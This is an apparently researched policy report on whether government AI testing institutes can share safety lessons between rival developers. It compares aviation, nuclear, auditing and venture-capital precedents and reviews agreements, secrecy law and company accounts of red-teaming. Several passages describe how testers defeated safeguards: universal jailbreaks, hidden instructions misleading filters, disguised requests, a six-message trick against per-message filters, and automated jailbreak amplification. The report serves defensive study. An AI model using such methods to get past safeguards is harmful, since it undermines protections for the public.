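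American plants became safer in the following decades, but the improvement can't all be credited to INPO. The federal regulator also tightened its rules after the accident, and every American operator belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with members. Utilities also had less to lose by sharing than most companies. When they founded INPO, most were regional monopolies, so a utility in Ohio lost no customers by teaching one in Pennsylvania to run a reactor.

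### Rivals that share an auditor

Auditors learn a great deal about a company's plans while checking its accounts, and large auditors often work for several companies in one industry. In October 1989 two of them, Ernst & Whinney and Arthur Young, merged to form Ernst & Young, which then had both Coca-Cola and PepsiCo as clients. It dropped PepsiCo within months, apparently because Coca-Cola asked it to.

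*Sharing Suppliers and Information Spillovers*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of California, treats mergers between audit firms as natural experiments, because a merger can give two rivals the same auditor although neither chose to share one. These rivals were more likely than other clients to leave after the merger, which suggests that they minded sharing. Large cuts in import tariffs, which expose companies to more competition, also made rivals in the affected industries about a tenth less likely to share an auditor.

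The reluctance was stronger among secretive manufacturers and in industries where a few companies dominate but entering a rival's market is fairly easy, as measured by low capital spending and similar products. AI fits this description only partly. A few companies dominate, and their products are similar enough for customers to switch, but developers spend enormous sums on computing.

The dissertation's second essay tests whether the fear is justified. Companies with the same auditor made more similar decisions about investment, research and advertising than companies with different auditors. That could be because similar companies choose the same auditor. But after Arthur Andersen, one of the largest auditors, collapsed in 2002 and its clients had to find new auditors, those clients' decisions became less alike, which suggests that the auditor had been carrying something between them.

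Shared auditors may help companies learn from each other without leaking secrets. In *Do Shared Auditors Facilitate Follow-on Innovation?*, Tian, Yan and Zuo (2026) studied how often American companies cited each other's patents between 2000 and 2018, using 162,483 pairs of companies and about 1.57 million yearly observations. Companies that used the same local audit office cited each other's patents 6.6% more. For pairs that came to share an office because of Andersen's collapse, the increase was 6.0%, and it appeared only after the new auditors had worked with them for a while. Patents are public, so nobody had to leak anything for companies to cite them. Tian and colleagues think auditors helped clients see which published inventions were commercially useful, though they couldn't observe what auditors told clients.

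Companies also seem to care which person holds their secrets. *Client Concerns About Information Spillovers from Sharing Audit Partners*, by Kang, Lennox and Pandey, found that rivals that feared leaks avoided sharing an audit partner, the person who leads the audit, but not an audit office. The results suggest that when leaks weren't a concern, sharing a partner could mean lower fees and fewer accounting errors. An institute could similarly assign rival developers different lead testers who work in the same office and discuss general methods, which would be less strict than separate teams.

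Similarly, auditors' professional rules protect a client's confidential information but not the general expertise that an auditor gains from working for it. An auditor can therefore carry good practice from one client to the next without breaching confidentiality. Passing on a specific warning is riskier. Consolidata, an American company, successfully sued the accounting firm Alexander Grant for telling other clients about Consolidata's affairs. Since then auditors have had a strong reason to hide any such transfer, which helps explain why researchers have to infer it from patents and spending.

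### Start-ups that share an investor

Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies, often join their boards and learn about their products in detail. The venture firm Mohr Davidow backed the genetics company 23andMe and then, in 2009, invested in a direct competitor, Navigenics. Pahnke, McDonald and colleagues (2015), in *Exposed*, asked whether sharing an investor with a competitor harms a company's innovation.

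The study covered all 147 venture-funded American start-ups that were founded between 1986 and 2007 and tried to develop devices for minimally invasive surgery. It had 1,400 yearly observations, and the main analysis used 1,131 of them. Two start-ups counted as competitors if their main products belonged to the same medical field, such as cardiology or urology. For each year, the researchers counted how many competitors shared an investor with a start-up and how many new devices the start-up got past the medical regulator. In a given year, 53% of start-ups shared an investor with at least one competitor.

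The table shows the estimated change in a start-up's new products when it goes from no such competitor to one. The estimates adjust for differences in age, funding, patents, region and other features.

| Start-up's position | Change in new products per year |
|---|---|
| All start-ups | −30% |
| The shared investor has backed the competitor in more funding rounds | −55% |
| The shared investor has backed the start-up in more funding rounds | About 0 |
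| The start-up was the first of the competitors to take the investor's money | −34% |
| The start-up is farther from the investor than the competitor is | −56% |
| The start-up is nearer to the investor than the competitor is | +21% |

Investors make most of their money from a few big successes, so they have a motive to help the start-up that looks most likely to win, even by passing on what they learned from another. The estimates fit that explanation, since the losses fall on start-ups that the investor seems to favour less. An industry expert told the researchers in an interview that the leaks consisted of product designs and regulatory information. Competitors also cited each other's patents about four times as often after they began sharing an investor, while the rate for companies that didn't compete rose less than threefold.

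Pahnke and colleagues never saw a leak, and a start-up would also suffer if its investor gave it less help. Their main estimate is only about two standard errors from zero by the figures in their table, which is weaker evidence than the significance level they report. When they matched start-ups that shared an investor with similar ones that didn't, the result was significant only at the 10% level. They also expected investors with good reputations to be more careful, because they would lose future business if they leaked, but start-ups' losses were larger with those investors. They suggest that reputable investors who back competitors may become less willing to help each start-up, which would harm it even without a leak.

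### Where AI developers fit

The cases differ in whether one firm's accident hurts the others, whether the broker gains by favouring one firm, how easily a lesson can be separated from the firm it came from, and how many firms take part.

| Third party | Effect of one firm's failure on the others | Third party's own stake | Separating a lesson from its source | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
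| NASA's reporting system | Harmful, since they share airspace and charts | None in any airline | Easy for shared hazards | Open to all aviation workers |
| MITRE, for ASIAS | Harmful, for the same reason | None in any airline | Easy in pooled data | 47 airlines and 88 business operators in 2019 |
| INPO | Harmful to the whole industry | Its members pay for it and share its interest in safety | Not attempted among members | All American nuclear operators |
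| Shared auditor | Often helpful to rivals | Wants to keep its largest clients | Easy only for general expertise | Few large auditors, many clients |
| Shared venture investor | Often helpful to rivals | Owns shares and needs a few big winners | Hard for product designs | 147 start-ups in the study |

AI developers share the consequences of some accidents but not others. A biological attack planned with one model's help could lead to rules for every developer, much as an accident at one nuclear plant threatens the others. Embarrassing answers from one model probably wouldn't. An institute will therefore probably find developers more willing to share lessons about catastrophic risks than about everyday flaws. The British and American institutes concentrate on catastrophic risks.

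Neither institute owns shares in a developer, so neither has a venture investor's motive for passing secrets to a favourite. But a government may favour developers for other reasons, and a foreign developer that dealt with the US centre might be in a similar position to the start-ups that were far from their investor. Developers that joined early could also be exposed, because the centre's testers have had longer to learn from them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the centre 20 months before Microsoft and xAI did.

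Aviation limited a different kind of stake, the power to punish, by keeping the people who receive safety reports apart from the people who impose penalties. NIST doesn't regulate AI developers, but its parent, the Commerce Department, also controls exports. The FAA can waive penalties for pilots who report safety problems, but an institute can't make developers the same offer because it has no penalties to waive. That offer would have to come from a regulator that does.

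It's also harder to hide the source of an AI safety lesson than the source of a report about a chart. The error in the Gipper chart had nothing to do with the airline whose crew might have noticed it. To fix a weakness like Alder's, Birch needs to know that a filter can fail when it checks each message separately, and that detail may be enough to identify Alder.

The patent study suggests a way around this. An institute could tell Birch which of the many published jailbreaks deserve urgent attention, based on which ones work on the strongest models. Birch would learn something useful from Alder's tests without the institute revealing any technique that wasn't already public.

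The small number of developers is the biggest obstacle to anonymity. NIST had announced agreements with five developers by May 2026. If the US centre warned Birch about a flaw in "another developer's" filter, Birch would have only four suspects, compared with 46 for a member of a pool of 47 airlines. If two of the four had filters that checked messages separately, and one of those two had just released a new model, Birch could make a good guess at which developer had the flaw.

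Averages don't solve the problem in a small group. Suppose an institute tells its members that, on average, 4 in every 100 jailbreak attempts succeed, and one member, Birch, knows that its own figure is 2.

| Members in the pool | What Birch can work out about the others |
|---|---|
| 2 | Alder's figure is exactly 6 |
| 3 | The other two average 5 |
| 5 | The other four average 4.5 |
| 47 | The other 46 average about 4.04 |

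With 47 members, Birch learns almost nothing about any particular rival. With three, a rumour about one competitor could tell it the other's figure.

An institute could hide the source of a warning by delaying it or making it vaguer, but the warning would then be less useful. It could also combine several developers' lessons in one notice, or use what it learns from models that anyone can download. If a warning might have come from a downloadable Chinese model, Birch would have less reason to suspect Alder. MITRE's Asia-Pacific project began in 2017 with four nations and 12 aviation organisations, so a pool much smaller than ASIAS can at least get started. Even that project had more members than an institute working with five developers would have.

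INPO's approach suits a small group better, because it shares lessons only with members and lets them know the source. AI developers compete for the same customers, so they would find that harder to accept than the utilities did. Alder, for example, would have to let Birch know exactly how its filter had failed.

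## What the testing agreements let the institutes keep and pass on

Whether an institute may tell Birch how Alder's filter failed depends on what Alder agreed to when it gave the testers access, and on the laws that protect companies' secrets. Most of the agreements aren't public, and nothing NIST or the British government has released about them covers this case.

### The American agreements

NIST announced US AISI's August 2024 memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic without publishing them. The institute would receive major new models before and after release, and work with each company on ways to measure and reduce risks. It also planned to give the companies feedback on "potential safety improvements to their models", so each company would hear about its own models. The announcement neither mentions nor rules out telling Anthropic what the testers had learned from OpenAI.

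When the US centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, NIST said the centre had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. All five developers may therefore now work under similar terms, but outsiders can't check because these texts aren't public either.

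The May announcement gives more detail on where information goes inside government. Evaluators from across the government may take part in the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts convened by the centre from several agencies. The centre can also run tests in classified settings. NIST said the agreements "support information-sharing", encourage voluntary improvements to products and give the government a clear picture of AI capabilities and international competition.

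"Information-sharing" could mean that developers inform the government, that the government informs developers, or that lessons pass from one developer to another. The rest of the announcement fits the first two meanings better, since it describes how information reaches the government and moves within it, but not how it would pass between companies. It comes closest to describing a hub where it presents the centre as industry's main point of contact for testing, joint research and the development of best practices, because best practices for an industry have to draw on the experience of more than one company.

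Sharing a finding about Alder's model within government does not help Birch, and each extra agency that sees it makes a leak more likely. In the worked example, p rises while s stays the same. A leak would matter most when a developer has supplied a model with reduced safeguards.

Classification also limits what testers can pass on. If they use secret questions about nuclear weapons, they can't show those questions to Birch staff who lack security clearance, and they may not be free to explain what Alder's model got right. They could still put the same questions to Birch's model and give Birch the result, but Birch would then learn that it has a problem without learning much about the cause.

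The centre is also looking for ways to test systems while seeing less confidential material. In March 2026 it signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for computing on data held by someone else. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two will study how to evaluate AI systems while the models, data or test questions stay confidential. A tester might then send a test to Alder's computers and get back only a score. Developers would have less to fear from a leak. But a tester who saw only scores would probably never discover why the filter missed the six messages, so the method would suit measuring capability much better than finding weaknesses.

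### The page that disappeared

By 11 May, six days after the announcement, the page had gone from the Commerce Department's website. The link led to an error message that day and later redirected to the centre's own site. Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) that it could not establish why, and that neither the department nor the White House responded immediately to its questions. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also reported that the department had given no explanation.

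In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, asked the commerce secretary to justify the removal. His letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026) set a deadline of 1 September. No text from the five agreements appears to have become public since the page went down.

The removal revealed less about the agreements than the headlines suggested. The page was a press release, and other copies survived, including a shorter version that NIST had emailed to subscribers. No one has reported that the department withdrew the agreements. But developers and outsiders lost the official description of what the government may do with a company's model, and an institute that wants rivals to trust it with secrets would normally want that description to be easy to find.

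### The British memoranda

The British government has published more. Its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed memoranda with three of the developers whose models UK AISI tests, and put the full texts on its website. The memoranda cover public services, science, data centres and economic growth, and each includes a passage about the institute.

| Memorandum | What it contains about UK AISI | Status |
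|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | The two sides will continue joint research on capabilities and security risks, and work together to reduce the risks | Voluntary, no end date |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | Cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information, safety research and work on safeguards | Voluntary, no end date |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Priority access to the company's most advanced models, joint research, and more exchange of technical information about capabilities and emerging security risks | Voluntary, 36 months |

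None of the three agreements contains a clause on confidentiality or on passing findings to other companies. The closest is a clause in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which requires both sides to handle shared data in line with privacy law and not to process personal data without a separate agreement. The clause doesn't apply to jailbreaks, because they aren't personal data.

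Despite this omission, UK AISI may be barred from sharing what it learns. All three memoranda leave room for separate binding agreements, and a company is unlikely to hand over an unreleased model without a confidentiality contract. Such contracts probably exist, though none seems to be public, and any rule on passing information to third parties would likely be in them.

Beaumont described the British memoranda as including commitments to work with the institute, which is a generous description of OpenAI's. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) commits the company to collaborate with the government on capabilities and security risks, but lists the information programme only as a possibility. The passage in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is firmer but covers only research that was already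 under way.

The memoranda also cover commercial plans. Under its memorandum, Google DeepMind plans to explore a version of its Gemini models for government departments, and under its own, OpenAI will look at joining the government's zones for new data centres. A rival might wonder whether the government treats a supplier's secrets with more care than those of a company it buys nothing from. A clause in the Google DeepMind memorandum partly answers this, as taking part will neither help nor harm the company when it competes for contracts. But the clause covers fairness in procurement, not the handling of test findings.

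UK AISI and Google DeepMind also announced a separate research memorandum on the same day in December 2025. Isaac and Larter (2025), writing for the company in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, say it will share proprietary models, data and ideas with the institute. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes "two-way collaboration" and joint publications. Neither side published the memorandum's text. On both accounts, the research topics are general ones, such as how to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and anything other developers learn from the work will come through publication.

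The clearest official statement about a hub predates all the British memoranda. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), UK AISI listed information exchange as one of its three core functions and promised "clear information-sharing channels" with private companies, among others. On the same page, it said it would keep the details of its test methods confidential to prevent gaming, and would publish only a selection of its results, with limits on proprietary material. The institute therefore claimed the role of a hub in principle, but would decide for itself what to pass on.

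### Between the two institutes

Official permission to share is much clearer between governments than between companies. The April 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes covers information-sharing and exchanges of expert staff, according to the U.S. Commerce Department's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. Exchanging staff could matter as much as exchanging documents, since testers who move from London to Washington bring the techniques they remember, as IDEO's designers did when they changed projects.

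UK AISI used this channel to pass its results on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to US AISI, according to FedScoop's report on the 2024 agreements, *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. US AISI had no agreement with Anthropic when it received the results. NIST (2025) later credited the two institutes' joint work with security improvements at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

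The American and British institutes have kept cooperating since the American one changed its name and mission. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* sets out a technology agreement between the two governments that covers better understanding of the most advanced models and an exchange of "talent" between the institutes. The British institute has since reached an agreement with Australia, in May 2026, to share information on emerging capabilities and risks and on good testing practice, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

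All of this moves knowledge from one government to another, so more testers might apply Alder's lesson to Birch's model. But none of these agreements, as announced, gives Birch a right to hear that lesson.

### American secrecy law

An American official who tells one company another's secrets can be committing a crime under the Trade Secrets Act. The Act bars federal employees from disclosing, without legal authority, information that relates to a company's trade secrets, processes, operations or style of work. The penalties are a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of the official's job. The Act covers what officials learn by examining a company as well as what the company gives them, so it may extend to weaknesses that the testers find themselves. Prosecutions are rare, and the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that a company cannot sue under the Act directly.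 But a company can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing information in breach of the Act.

The Freedom of Information Act is a separate risk for developers because anyone, including a competitor, can use it to request government records. Its fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that they obtained from someone outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Developers therefore have good reason to insist on a promise of confidentiality in their testing agreements.

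This exemption covers only information that comes from outside the government, which leaves a gap that matters for testing. Alder's design documents clearly meet that condition. A score that the centre's own testers measured is harder to classify, and courts have generally protected officials' own records only where releasing them would reveal what a company had supplied.

Cooperative research and development agreements, or CRADAs, close much of this gap. They are contracts between a federal laboratory and an outside partner, such as the agreement with OpenMined. By statute, the laboratory must not disclose confidential commercial information it gets from its partner. It may also protect the results of the joint research for up to five years if they would have been confidential had they come from the partner. If Alder's testing agreement were a CRADA, the centre could lawfully keep the six-message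 trick out of public records for up to five years, even though its own testers invented it. NIST called the 2024 documents memoranda of understanding, and its announcements don't make clear whether any of the five agreements is a CRADA.

The five-year protection is optional, so the laboratory's director could let a general lesson circulate. A developer that wanted more certainty would have to negotiate for it.

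### British secrecy law

English law protects confidential information even without a contract. Under the classic test from *Coco v A N Clark (Engineers) Ltd* (1969), a breach of confidence requires that the information was confidential in nature, that the recipient received it in circumstances that created a duty of confidence, and that the recipient used it without permission. UK AISI's memoranda with the three developers are not legally binding, but that wouldn't free it from this duty.

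The British rule covers unauthorised use as well as disclosure. If the tester got the idea for the six messages from Alder's confidential documents, Alder could argue that trying them on Birch's model uses its secret for a purpose Alder never agreed to. The American Trade Secrets Act applies only to disclosure, so the British institute may have less freedom than the US centre on this point.

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets the public request documents from British government bodies, but two of its exemptions can cover a developer's secrets. Section 41 exempts information that a public body obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that the owner could sue over. This exemption is absolute, meaning the Act doesn't require officials to weigh it against the public interest, though a court may consider the public interest when deciding whether a breach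 of confidence occurred. Section 43 exempts trade secrets and any information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests. It can protect the institute's own findings as well as what a company supplied, but officials have to release the information if the public interest in releasing it is stronger than the public interest in withholding it.

Both countries' information laws govern what an institute must give to people who ask. They don't require it to keep quiet about things it is free to share, or to warn Birch. The table applies the rules to the running example, assuming Alder has given no special permission. A court could disagree with the middle rows.

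| What the institute has | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's documents on how its filter works | May not disclose them to Birch; may refuse public requests | May not disclose or use them outside the agreed purpose; may refuse public requests |
| The six-message trick, with Alder's name on it | Disclosure to Birch is risky, since it relates to Alder's operations | Disclosure is risky if the tester relied on Alder's documents; section 43 may cover a public request |
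| The trick tried on Birch's model, with no mention of Alder | Probably allowed | Allowed if the tester didn't rely on Alder's secrets |
| Advice that filters should read whole conversations | Allowed, unless it gives Alder away | Allowed, unless it gives Alder away |

The law thus gives the institutes the most freedom to pass on the least specific lessons, and to reuse a trick learned from one model in tests of the next without disclosing it. Alder can expand that freedom by consenting. A single sentence in each agreement would be enough, for example one allowing the institute to reuse and share attack methods ninety days after reporting them, without naming the company or revealing its design. The public documents don't show whether any developer has agreed to something like this.

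### Two proposals for what should pass

To fill the gap, Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed three tiers for what the two institutes should tell the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of similar government bodies. The tier for a piece of useful information depends on whether it could include a company's sensitive proprietary information and whether a leak could speed up work on more capable models or raise national security risks.

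If the answer to both questions is no, the institutes should share by default. Thurnherr put testing standards, testing software and definitions of an AI incident in this tier. If an answer is unclear, they should decide case by case, as with detailed test methods, forecasts, and test results once the model is on sale. If either answer is yes, they should withhold the information from the network, though they might share it with a trusted ally. This last tier includes test results from before a model's launch, access to unreleased models and reports of cyber incidents at the companies.

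Thurnherr is cautious mainly because companies could stop cooperating if the institutes shared too widely. She notes that this concern would weaken if governments gained the power to compel disclosure. She also sees risks in sharing harmless information, since institutes that all use the same methods might all miss the same problem.

The scheme would give rival developers nothing directly, because only governments receive the information. Birch might benefit later from a better test or a common standard. The six-message trick would be in the most restricted tier until Alder's model launched and in the middle tier afterwards, so even governments would share it slowly with each other.

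*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) went much further. It proposed that developers report safety information to government bodies, with part of it also going to other developers and independent experts. Information about risks, harms and safety measures would go to everyone taking part, but details of training, computing power and planned models would go only to the government. The proposal came partly from inside the industry, since three of the ten authors worked at Google DeepMind.

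Only developers that contribute would receive anything. This rule is meant to stop free-riding, but like the members-only hub in the worked example, it has a drawback for Cedar. Kolt and colleagues also saw that each company might hesitate to join without an assurance that its competitors would. They suggested that developers commit together in advance and pay a deposit, refunded in stages if they took part in good faith.

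In the example, at a leak risk of 0.3, a developer loses 1.5 by contributing its lesson, so it might join, read the others' reports and keep its own lesson back. A deposit above 1.5 would remove the incentive to do this, but only if someone could tell that the developer had hidden something. An institute that had tested the developer's model would often be able to tell, so it could do more for the scheme than pass on reports.

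The two proposals treat the kinds of safety lesson very differently.

| Kind of lesson | Thurnherr: to other governments' institutes | Kolt and colleagues: to developers that contribute |
|---|---|---|
| A specific weakness | Not by default before launch; case by case afterwards | Yes, as a result of safety testing |
| How a safeguard works | Not by default if proprietary | Yes, in detail |
| Test methods | Standards and software by default; detailed methods case by case | Yes, for dangerous capabilities |
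| A capability result | Not by default before launch; case by case afterwards | Yes, if the capability is dangerous |
| An incident | Not by default for cyber incidents at companies | Yes, including near misses |

Under the reporting framework, Birch would hear about the six messages and perhaps about Alder's repair, but not about the details of the model's architecture or training data. The reports could leave out Alder's name, though Kolt and colleagues admit that a reader might guess it from the tests. They also concede that safety information is hard to separate from commercial information. In their biological examples, results from tests of a model's general skill in laboratory science would go only to the government, while results from tests of its ability to help make a pathogen would also go to rivals. A company could learn a good deal about a competitor's scientific models from the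 pathogen results.

Developers risk more under this framework than under Thurnherr's scheme, and they would depend on legislators for some of their protection. Kolt and colleagues suggest that a law could punish companies for false reports and shield them from liability for what they report, much as the FAA waives penalties for pilots.

Neither institute appears to have adopted either proposal. NIST's announcements and the British memoranda contain no tiers and no rule of reciprocity. The institutes have done some things that resemble Thurnherr's scheme, such as releasing testing software for free and giving the Claude 3.5 Sonnet results to a close ally, but both happened before she published it. Reciprocity would be a bigger change because each developer has its own agreement with the government, and a contract that only Alder has signed can't require Birch to share in return. The institutes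 would have to bring the rivals into a common agreement or write the same promise into every separate one.

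## What tested developers say they learned

The public agreements don't entitle Birch to hear about Alder's filter. The evidence of what Alder hears is much better, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both described weaknesses the institutes found and the changes that followed. Their accounts also show how much the testers knew about both companies' defences at the same time, which matters for whether a lesson could have passed from one company to the other.

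### The joint tests of 2024

In November 2024 the American and British institutes shared results from parallel pre-release tests of one model for the first time, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). The model was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and the strength of its safeguards.

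The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on 22 October. US AISI had tried publicly available jailbreaks, which worked in most cases. UK AISI had added jailbreaks it developed privately, and it also routinely got past the safeguards. Anthropic could have tried the public jailbreaks itself, so the private ones were probably the more useful part of the feedback. The institutes' summary doesn't mention any changes Anthropic made in response. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* presents the tests as part of the company's work with outside experts.

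A month later, US AISI and UK AISI published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. OpenAI, too, had received the findings before it released the model. This time the institutes tested only the model's abilities, so OpenAI learned nothing from them about o1's safeguards.

OpenAI got a better biology test because US AISI had already piloted the new method on Anthropic's Claude. The method let models use specialist software for analysing biological data. When US AISI then used it on OpenAI's o1, o1's scores rose, particularly on tasks involving DNA and protein sequences. The method contained none of Anthropic's secrets and exposed no flaw in Claude, so the institute had little reason to hold it back.

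In 2024 the testers had only a short time with each model, and perhaps little access. Anthropic released the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June, after UK AISI had tested it. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the institute had probably received the shallowest possible access, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. Anthropic had also said that its techniques for getting answers the model would normally refuse to give were internal. The post warned that users with more time might find dangerous abilities that such a tester had missed. Its claim about access was a guess, but a year later the companies described far deeper access.

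### OpenAI: an agent and a set of biological safeguards

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two projects, one with each institute.

In July the US centre looked for security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user and can use websites where the user has logged in. OpenAI had given the centre early access, which helped the testers understand the system, and they attacked it after its release.

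The testers found two new weaknesses that, in certain circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. At first they thought other protections in the product made both weaknesses useless to an attacker, but with further work they developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. They told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day.

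OpenAI credited a team that combined expertise in conventional cybersecurity and in attacks on AI agents. A company that kept those specialists apart might have dismissed the two weaknesses, as the testers nearly did.

The specific weaknesses were of little use once OpenAI had fixed them, but other developers that sell agents could use the general lesson that a software flaw may look harmless until someone combines it with an attack on the AI model. OpenAI published this lesson in its account about two months after the tests. The US centre could have warned other developers sooner without naming OpenAI, but nothing in the companies' or the institutes' accounts suggests that it did.

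The British project began in May and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, in August. UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks that would defeat OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Its testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked it again. The teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special versions of its system to follow up on the testers' findings.

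OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led to engineering changes in the product, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and others to retraining parts of its classifiers, the models that pick out harmful content. OpenAI also used a set of the institute's universal jailbreaks to measure and improve its monitoring, and it corrected configuration errors that had let harmful material through unchecked. The company doesn't say whether every report led to a change.

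According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end of testing. Finding a universal jailbreak then took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded. This is better evidence of improvement than the number of reports, because the testers knew the system much better in August than in May and would have found it easier to defeat if the safeguards had not improved. But OpenAI gives no figures for how long an attack took at the beginning and at the end.

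OpenAI does describe one transfer of lessons within the company. When it designed protections for its agents, it used what it had learned from its work on biological safeguards, including the tests with UK AISI. If such lessons help with a different kind of product, they could plausibly help a different company too.

OpenAI also says that working closely with developers gives governments the experience to develop best practices, which then improve security across the industry. Each institute would then spread lessons between developers through publication, but OpenAI gives no example of a practice that reached a competitor this way.

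### Anthropic: a filter that needed a new design

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work with both institutes on Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters that detect and block jailbreaks. The institutes tested several versions, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found weaknesses before and after release.

| What the testers found | What Anthropic did |
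|---|---|
| Hidden instructions could mislead early versions of the filters | Patched the weaknesses |
| A universal jailbreak got past the standard detection methods | Restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness |
| Attackers could disguise harmful requests | Improved the detection of disguised content |
| Universal jailbreaks could exploit blind spots in Anthropic's particular defences | Made targeted changes to the filters |
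| An automated system could turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was still using the result to improve the safeguards |

The second finding had the largest effect. Anthropic concluded that the filters' design had an underlying flaw and replaced it, instead of only blocking that one attack. A rival with a similar filter would probably learn more from this finding than from the other four. However, Anthropic publicly reported that the old design had failed but didn't describe the new one.

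The institutes also advised Anthropic on matters beyond particular attacks. They questioned what evidence it needed to support its view of the risks, how it monitored models after release and how quickly it could respond to new problems. An institute could give the same advice to another developer without disclosing anything confidential.

### What the companies handed over

Both companies gave the testers material that outsiders never see. The table covers OpenAI's work with UK AISI and Anthropic's work with both institutes.

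| Kind of material | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased safeguards | Prototypes | Prototypes |
| Models with weaker protection | Versions with certain safeguards removed | Versions ranging from no protection to full protection |
| Information about the defences | Details of their design | Details of their design, known weaknesses and internal reports |
| Rules on harmful content | Internal guidance on biological misuse | Detailed policies, including specific prohibited requests |
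| Signals while an attack was under way | The written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations | The scores that the classifiers gave each message |
| Relaxed conditions | Some protections and account bans switched off | None mentioned |

Anthropic said that this openness let the testers concentrate on the most likely weak points. The company was in daily contact with them at critical times. OpenAI pointed out that the same help made the tests less realistic, because some of the failures would have been much harder for a real attacker to find. So although UK AISI made more than a dozen reports, criminals could not necessarily have found those failures easily.

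Compared with the short tests of 2024, this is strong evidence that both companies thought the feedback was worth the risk of a leak. Anthropic gave its testers a list of known weaknesses, which is about the most damaging document a tester could lose. Government pressure would not easily explain daily contact with the testers and custom-built test versions, though it might explain why a company signs an agreement.

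Deep access also makes lessons harder to pass on. An attack that depends on Alder's design documents may not work on Birch's model, and English law may forbid the tester from trying it there. Public jailbreaks raise neither problem, but Birch can find those without an institute. The most portable lessons fall between these two kinds, such as a new type of attack that a tester can explain without describing any company's design.

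### Did the testers carry lessons across?

UK AISI tried to break OpenAI's safeguards from May to August 2025. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May and Opus 4.1 in August, both institutes tested its filters. The two rounds of testing must have overlapped, and the defences were similar. Both companies used separate models to check conversations for harmful content, and both asked the testers to find universal jailbreaks.

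The same people may have done both jobs. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, a short note published alongside the companies' accounts, describes a single team whose specialists work closely with "model providers". The institute doesn't say whether each company has its own lead tester. Rivals worried about leaks seem to prefer that arrangement when they share an audit office.

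Automated attacks are the most suggestive overlap between the two companies' accounts. Anthropic reported that government testers had built systems that improve an attack step by step. OpenAI reported that UK AISI had found some of its universal jailbreaks with automated techniques. If these were the same software, UK AISI was using a tool it had refined on one company's filters to find weaknesses in the other's. But Anthropic doesn't say which institute built the system it described, and automated searches for jailbreaks were already a common research method.

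In their four accounts, neither the two companies nor the two institutes say that testers used at one company what they had learned at the other. OpenAI praised UK AISI's skill at turning knowledge of a system's design into attacks, but did not say where the testers had acquired that skill. Each company also had a reason to keep quiet about any transfer. For example, OpenAI's customers might not like to hear that weaknesses in its systems had helped train the people who protect Claude.

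Neither company objected to the possibility either. Anthropic wrote that it was heartened to see other developers working with the institutes, so it knew its testers also worked with competitors, but it still gave them its design documents. It presumably trusted them to protect the documents and didn't mind if they used their general skills elsewhere.

Suppose testers spend three weeks on Alder's filter before discovering that it handles long conversations badly. When they move to Birch, they try long conversations on the first day. Birch gets the finding three weeks earlier than it otherwise would, perhaps in time to change its product before launch. An outsider could look for this effect by comparing how long testers took to find the same type of weakness at successive companies, but neither institute has published those times.

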